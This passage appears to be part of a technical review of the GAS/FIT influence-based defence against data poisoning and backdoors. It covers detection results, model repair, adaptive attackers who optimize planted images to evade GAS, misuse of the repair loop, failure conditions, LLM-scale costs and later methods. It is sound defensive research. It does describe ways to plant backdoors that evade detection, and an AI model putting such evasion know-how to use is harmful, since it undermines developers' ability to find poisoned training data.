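| Clean-label image poisoning | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.16 (distance) |

Distance worked well for some image backdoors. It scored 0.94 with the one-pixel trigger on airplanes, slightly above GAS at 0.93, but only 0.30 with the noise trigger. No simple ranking did well on every attack, and a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell which ranking to use.

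In the two cases that Hammoudeh and Lowd plotted, the distributions of GAS scores looked as FIT requires. For ordinary inputs, the training examples' scores were close to a normal distribution. For targets, the planted examples formed a separate group with much higher scores.

The weakest results were GAS-L's on the clean-label attack, where its averages for the four class pairs ranged from 0.33 to 0.62. Hammoudeh and Lowd say FIT did worse on this attack because the estimators were slightly worse at finding its planted images. That can't explain most of the gap between GAS and GAS-L, since GAS-L found those images almost as well (0.85 against 0.90). FIT ranks a target against other inputs, so the likelier reason is that some ordinary photographs also have heavy tails under GAS-L. This matters in practice because GAS-L was the better choice for the image backdoor and for text, and a defender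 has to choose before knowing the attack.

Hammoudeh and Lowd also overstate the result for GAS. They take an average AUPRC above 0.8 to mean an average rank better than 1.25, because 1/0.8 = 1.25, and conclude that the target ranked first about three times in four. But with a single target, the average rank is always at least the inverse of the average AUPRC, so an average AUPRC of 0.8 means an average rank of 1.25 or worse.

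An average AUPRC of 0.8 can correspond to very different average ranks for the target. The average rank is 1.4 if the target comes first in 60% of trials and second in the rest, but 91 if it comes first in 80% of trials and last of 451 in the rest.

An average of 0.8 does guarantee something about first places. Any lower place contributes at most 0.5, so if $p$ is the share of trials in which the target comes first,

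$$p + 0.5\,(1-p) \ge 0.8 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \ge 0.6$$

The same calculation with the measured 0.83 gives at least 66%, which is still a strong result for one photograph among 451. For GAS-L, an average of 0.48 doesn't guarantee any first places.

### Repairing the model

The repair tests began with a randomly chosen true target, so they leave out any mistakes FIT would have made in finding one. (*Delta-Influence*, a later method for tracing planted data, also starts from one test input known to be affected.) These are the results with GAS:

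| Attack | Planted examples removed | Clean examples removed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 98.4% | 0.07% | 0.0 |
| Image backdoor | 87.6% | 0.50% | −0.1 |
| Text poisoning | 99.6% | 0.02% | +0.2 |
| Clean-label image poisoning | 65.1% | 0.02% | 0.0 |

The loop removed few clean images in every test. It removed the largest share, 1.4%, for the noise trigger on airplanes, where accuracy fell by 0.4 points.

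The loop always fixes the target it works on, so the useful measure for a backdoor is the attack's success rate on other targets. With GAS, that rate fell from 100% to 4.7% for the speech backdoor and from 90.5% to 11.9% for the image backdoor. With GAS-L, the final rates were 6.5% for speech and 6.7% for images. Hammoudeh and Lowd conclude that finding a single target almost entirely stops the attack everywhere. That slightly overstates GAS's result on the image backdoor, where the attack still succeeded on about one in eight triggered images after the repair.

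For the clean-label attack, about a third of the planted images stayed in the training set. When the attack made frogs look like deer to the model, GAS ranked the planted images almost perfectly (0.96), yet the loop removed only 36% of them, presumably because it ended once the target's label changed. Poor ranking therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason that planted images remained. Stopping when the label changes is enough to correct the prediction, but an analyst who wants to trace the attacker through the planted data would need to keep reading down the ranking after that.

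### Varying the attack and the method

Hammoudeh and Lowd also varied the number of planted examples, using only amounts at which the attack worked at least half the time. Given a true target, both versions of GAS found the planted reviews almost perfectly, whether there were 10 or 50. For the image backdoor, GAS's score rose from 0.85 to 0.98 as the planted share rose from 1% to 5%. For the clean-label attack, its score ranged between 0.73 and 0.91, with no clear trend.

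TracInCP often got worse with more planted examples. Its average fell from 0.58 with 10 planted reviews to 0.32 with 50, and from 0.50 with 50 clean-label images to 0.24 with 400. The text results varied a lot between trials, but the decline is what one would expect from the group effect.

Hammoudeh and Lowd describe FIT's performance as remarkably stable when $k$, its setting for upper-tail heaviness, changes. Their dedicated test supports this for two attacks. Changing $k$ from 1 to 25 moved the text results by about 2% at most, and changing it from 2 to 50 moved the image backdoor results by less than 6%.

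That test did not include the clean-label attack, but the experiments on the number of planted images did, with $k$ at 2, as in the main tests, and at 10. With 50 planted images, GAS scored 0.76 when $k$ was 2 and 0.75 when it was 10, while GAS-L fell from 0.40 to 0.19. With $k$ at 2, a simple distance ranking also scored 0.40, so GAS-L had no advantage over it. The choice of $k$ therefore matters little for GAS but can matter a lot for GAS-L on a hard attack.

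In the speech experiments with few planted recordings, Hammoudeh and Lowd lowered $k$ whenever the training set had fewer than 10 of them, which a real defender couldn't do. GAS scored between 0.78 and 0.96 in these tests, but a defender who kept $k$ at 10 would probably have done worse at the low end.

The more direct correction, which divides by the size of the loss derivative alone, reached an AUPRC of 0.998 on the handwritten zeros and did about as well as GAS on the two backdoor attacks. Hammoudeh and Lowd had not finished collecting the clean-label results when they submitted the paper, so the comparison leaves out the attack where GAS had the most room to improve.

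Finally, Hammoudeh and Lowd tested whether GAS needs the whole of training by computing it from only the first or only the last checkpoint and comparing the results with the full sum. In the image backdoor test on cars and dogs, the first checkpoint scored below 0.05 because the network still had random parameters. The last checkpoint scored between 0.86 and 1.00, depending on the trigger. The last checkpoint was also much better than the first for text.

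The order was reversed for the clean-label attack, with the first checkpoint scoring between 0.77 and 0.91 and the last between 0.60 and 0.84. This may be because the attacker designs the images using the pretrained network, which is the first checkpoint, and fine-tuning then changes that network. The full sum beat both checkpoints in every case. Hammoudeh and Lowd say that it beat the best single checkpoint, but they report only the first and last, so one from the middle of training might have done as well. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell which checkpoint to use, and adding up the scores avoids having to choose.

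## Informed attackers, limits and later studies

An attacker who knows that the defender uses GAS will look for examples to plant that change the target's label without scoring highly. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested two such attackers, both on images.

### Attackers who try to look uninfluential

The first attacker keeps the image backdoor's trigger but chooses which photographs carry it, picking the 150 of 2,000 candidates that score lowest on a stand-in model. To make the test hard, Hammoudeh and Lowd gave the stand-in the real model's random starting values, which an actual attacker wouldn't know.

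The choice of photographs made little difference. AUPRC for the planted images fell from nearly 1 to between 0.925 and 0.947, depending on the stand-in and the version of GAS. All the planted images still carried the same trigger, which probably makes their gradients resemble the target's. This test covered only the ranking of planted images for a known target, not the search for the target.

To test a second, stronger attacker, Hammoudeh and Lowd modified the clean-label attack, on which their method had done worst. They gave the algorithm that alters the images the added objective of lowering the images' GAS scores, which it estimates from saved copies of a stand-in model. For comparison, they ran the same attack without this objective. The table shows results averaged over four class pairs.

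| Measure | Evasion off | Evasion on |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 64.3% | 63.1% |
| AUPRC for planted images, GAS | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| AUPRC for the target, FIT with GAS | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| AUPRC for the target, FIT with GAS-L | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| AUPRC for the target, best distance ranking | 0.38 | 0.40 |

GAS still worked fairly well when the attacker tried to evade detection. Its average score was 0.78, which, with one target per trial, means that the target ranked first in at least 56% of trials. GAS-L did no better than a simple distance ranking. The repair loop still corrected the target's label, but with GAS it left an average of 60% of the planted images in the training set.

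The attack succeeded 63.1% of the time when it was designed to evade GAS, against 77.9% for the standard version. Most of the drop came from the limits of Hammoudeh and Lowd's hardware, though they present it as a result of evasion. Estimating GAS scores took so much memory that they had to use fewer planted images and only four copies of the stand-in model. These reductions alone cut the success rate to 64.3%, and the evasion objective lowered it by only another 1.2 points. The limited attack was also harder to trace even without evasion, with GAS scoring 0.73 on it and 0.90 on the standard version.

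There is better evidence that trying to evade detection makes the attack less likely to succeed. When Hammoudeh and Lowd doubled the weight on evasion, the success rate fell to 50.0%, and at ten times the weight it fell to 4.8%. They expected this conflict because planted images work by resembling the target inside the network, which also tends to align their gradients with the target's. But they don't report how well GAS detected the attack at the higher weights, and some attackers would accept a 50% chance of success.

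The memory limit may also be less of an obstacle than they suggest. They argue that optimizing against GAS takes memory proportional to the square of the number of parameters. Their network has about 6.6 million parameters, so storing one number for every pair would take more than 100 terabytes. Yet the attack ran on a card with 11.5 gigabytes of memory, and they say it increased memory use by a factor of twelve or more. An attacker with better equipment could use more stand-in copies and estimate GAS more accurately. Their experiments don't show how well GAS would work against that attacker.

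### Misuse of the repair loop

Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that an attacker who wants to lower the model's overall accuracy could exploit the repair loop, which removes training data until the target's label changes. Suppose the attacker plants a backdoor that ties a trigger to the label "dog", then submits a photograph of a dog with the trigger on it. The model labels the photograph correctly, but the planted images strongly influence that prediction, so FIT may rank it as a target. If it does, the loop removes training data until the model mislabels the photograph.

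That requires removing a lot of data, because thousands of ordinary dog photographs also support the correct label. Across three triggers and both versions of GAS, the loop removed 28% to 51% of the clean data, and accuracy fell by 6 to 21 percentage points. Dogs with the trigger usually looked less suspicious than real targets, but Hammoudeh and Lowd found that FIT could mistake one for a target 5% to 20% of the time, depending on the trigger, and an attacker could keep trying.

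Their simplest remedy is to have a person check the target's true label before the repair begins. Here that person would find that "dog" is correct and nothing needs repair. They also suggest capping how much data the loop may remove before someone investigates.

The paper's results suggest that a cap on removals would work against this misuse. In the main repair tests, the loop removed on average at most 1.6% of the clean data in any setup, so a cap at 5% of the training set would have stopped the misuse without blocking those repairs. The cap would also have to be higher than the share of the data an attacker could plausibly plant, or it would interrupt genuine repairs.

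### When the method can miss an attack

Hammoudeh and Lowd name three conditions under which their method may fail. One is that the attacker plants fewer than $k$ examples, where FIT judges each candidate by its $k$-th ranked score. They see this as a risk only when the target is easy to influence. Shafahi and colleagues found such targets in their dog and fish experiments, where one planted image was enough for the attack to succeed every time.

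The method may also fail if planted examples are so common that they are no longer outliers. Hammoudeh and Lowd caution that this could happen at, for example, 10% of the training data, but they did not measure that threshold. In one experiment, they planted 1,000 images in a training set of 10,000, with the triggers at half their usual strength. For a known target, GAS still ranked the planted images well, including the least influential tenth.

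That experiment didn't test FIT, which may be more vulnerable because, with several classes, it usually standardizes scores within the candidate's predicted label. Suppose a training set of 10,000 has ten classes, with 900 clean examples in each, and the attacker plants 1,000 more labeled "bird". The planted examples then outnumber the clean birds, so the median falls among their scores and they no longer stand out from it.

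The last condition is that the planted examples look no more influential than clean ones, which both informed attackers tried to achieve. Hammoudeh and Lowd say that an attacker's ability to do this depends on the data, the model, the target and the attack. Inputs that the model is already unsure about are probably the most vulnerable, since a small influence can change their predicted labels.

### Computing cost

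FIT's running time grows in proportion to

$$|\theta| \times n \times |\mathcal{T}| \times m$$

where $|\theta|$ is the number of parameters, $n$ the number of training examples, $|\mathcal{T}|$ the number of checkpoints and $m$ the number of candidate inputs. The defender can save time by computing each training gradient once and using it for several candidates, as many as fit in memory.

Hammoudeh and Lowd timed GAS on a single Nvidia K80, a graphics card that was already old in 2022. The table's last column is the time per candidate in a batch multiplied by the number of candidates in the target-finding tests.

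| Attack | One candidate alone | One candidate in a batch | All candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 43 minutes | 8 minutes | 1.3 days |
| Image backdoor | 2.6 hours | 25 minutes | 4.9 days |
| Text poisoning | 7.7 hours | 2.5 hours | 13 days |
| Clean-label image poisoning | 6.7 hours | 35 minutes | 11 days |

By comparison, the Deep k-NN defense took about four minutes on the clean-label attack. Newer GPUs would be much faster than the K80. The defender can also split the work across many machines because each score is independent.

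For the text attack, Hammoudeh and Lowd used a two-phase shortcut. The first phase ranks all the candidates using very few checkpoints, perhaps only the last. The second computes full scores for only the most suspicious candidates, perhaps the top tenth. The text model had 12 checkpoints, so these settings would cut the computation by about 80%.

They noticed no meaningful loss of performance on text. The shortcut is riskier for the clean-label attack, where the last checkpoint alone ranked the planted images much worse than the full sum did. If the first phase discards the real target, the second phase can't recover it.

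The amount of computation would be a much more serious problem for a large language model. GAS needs the gradient of every training example at every checkpoint, so each checkpoint takes about as much computation as one pass through the training data. Developers often train large language models with roughly one pass through most of the data, so scoring all the data at a single checkpoint would take about as much computation as the original training. This is an inference from the formula, since the largest model Hammoudeh and Lowd tested had 125 million parameters. Checking the much smaller datasets that developers use for fine-tuning is more realistic.

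If attackers need only a nearly constant number of documents, as Souly and colleagues found, the planted documents would be a tiny share of a large dataset, and so rare enough to stand out. This too is an inference, because the study measured attacks and did not test GAS.

A larger dataset produces more high scores by chance, so planted documents would have to score higher to stand out. If clean scores followed a normal distribution, the tenth largest would rise from about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean among 10,000 examples to about 4.8 among ten million. FIT also groups candidates by their predicted labels, which a model that writes free-form text doesn't assign.

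### Later work on influence and planted data

*Delta-Influence* offers another way to trace planted examples from one test input that the defender already knows is affected. It uses EK-FAC, an approximation that makes influence functions practical for larger networks. The defender changes the test image's label and blurs, rotates or recolors the image, then computes the influence scores again. Planted examples should lose influence, because the altered image no longer matches what they taught the model. For training example $z_i$ and alteration $g_j$, the change is

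$$\Delta_{ij} = I(z_i, g_j(z_{\text{te}})) - I(z_i, z_{\text{te}})$$

The method flags a training example if its score drops by more than a set amount under nearly all the alterations.

The Delta-Influence experiments covered three attacks on each of two image collections. Retraining without the images that Delta-Influence flagged brought the attack's success rate below 5% in all six cases, compared with only three when EK-FAC scores were used directly. In one test on CIFAR-10, the attacker hid a faint pattern in 500 of the 50,000 training images. EK-FAC flagged all 500, but the reported precision implies that it flagged about 17,000 images in total, compared with about 3,800 for Delta-Influence.

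EK-FAC did better on Imagenette, a collection of larger photographs, where it stopped all three attacks. But it flagged more clean images than Delta-Influence did, which lowered the model's accuracy. These results show that EK-FAC can work for this task but is unreliable.

The study compared Delta-Influence with five other methods but not with GAS, so it doesn't show which works better. The formula suggests that Delta-Influence keeps the low-loss penalty, because both terms contain the training example's gradient as a factor. A planted example with a very short gradient will therefore also show a very small change. Renormalizing the training gradients first might help.

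One of the three attacks, Witches' Brew, makes the gradients of the planted images point in the direction that would give the target its wrong label. GAS measures this kind of alignment, so it ought to do well against Witches' Brew, but Hammoudeh and Lowd didn't test it on that attack.

On CIFAR-10, Delta-Influence found only 19% of the images planted by Witches' Brew, yet removing everything it flagged stopped the attack. Removing the other 81% of the planted images had no effect on the attack. The study concludes that a few planted images cause nearly all of the attack's effect. If so, a detection method could stop such an attack without a high AUPRC, a score that depends on finding every planted image.

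But the flagged set also contained about 2,800 clean images, while the comparison removed no clean images. Losing those images may have helped change the target's label. A run that removed only those clean images would test this.

*Unlearning-Enhanced Website Fingerprinting Attack* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to models that guess which website a user of the Tor anonymity network is visiting. Its method also starts from a few test inputs known to be poisoned, so it doesn't address FIT's task of finding the target.

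Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct a different error from the low-loss penalty. Ordinary influence functions ignore the fact that removing an example also changes the Hessian. When a model has many parameters relative to its training examples, they often underestimate the effect of removal as a result. For logistic regression, Rubinstein and Hopkins multiply each example's score by

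$$\frac{1}{1-h_i}, \qquad h_i = p_i(1-p_i)\, x_i^{\top} H^{-1} x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the example's feature vector, $p_i$ is the probability that the model assigns to one of the two classes, and $H$ is the Hessian of the total training loss.

This correction hardly affects a group of similar planted examples. If $m$ of them are identical, they add $m\,p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i x_i^{\top}$ to $H$, so $h_i$ can't exceed $1/m$. With 50 copies, the correction raises each score by at most about 2%, whereas the low-loss penalty can shrink a score several hundredfold.

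Rubinstein and Hopkins tried their method on a simple form of poisoning, adding one mislabeled photograph to a set of car and truck photographs. The method predicted the effect of removing that photograph much better than ordinary influence functions did. However, a lone mislabeled example often has a high loss, so this is nearly the opposite of the problem that GAS addresses. They compared their method with ordinary influence functions and an approximation that requires more computation, but not with GAS. They don't expect their method to be a secure general defense.

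The method in *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) needs neither gradients from the poisoned model nor a known target. It starts with a small set of training examples that an expert has confirmed as clean or planted. A separate network converts every image into a list of features, and the method classifies each remaining image by its similarity to the confirmed ones. In CIFAR-10 tests of clean-label attacks without triggers, it found at least 480 of 500 planted images every time and discarded less than 2% of the training data.

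Han and colleagues don't mention GAS in their review of earlier defenses, but the two methods could complement each other. An expert could inspect the images GAS ranks highest and confirm the first planted examples. This would be difficult for clean-label attacks. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed over 86% of planted images that had slightly altered content and correct labels. A person would probably recognize the target's wrong label more easily than the planted images that caused it.
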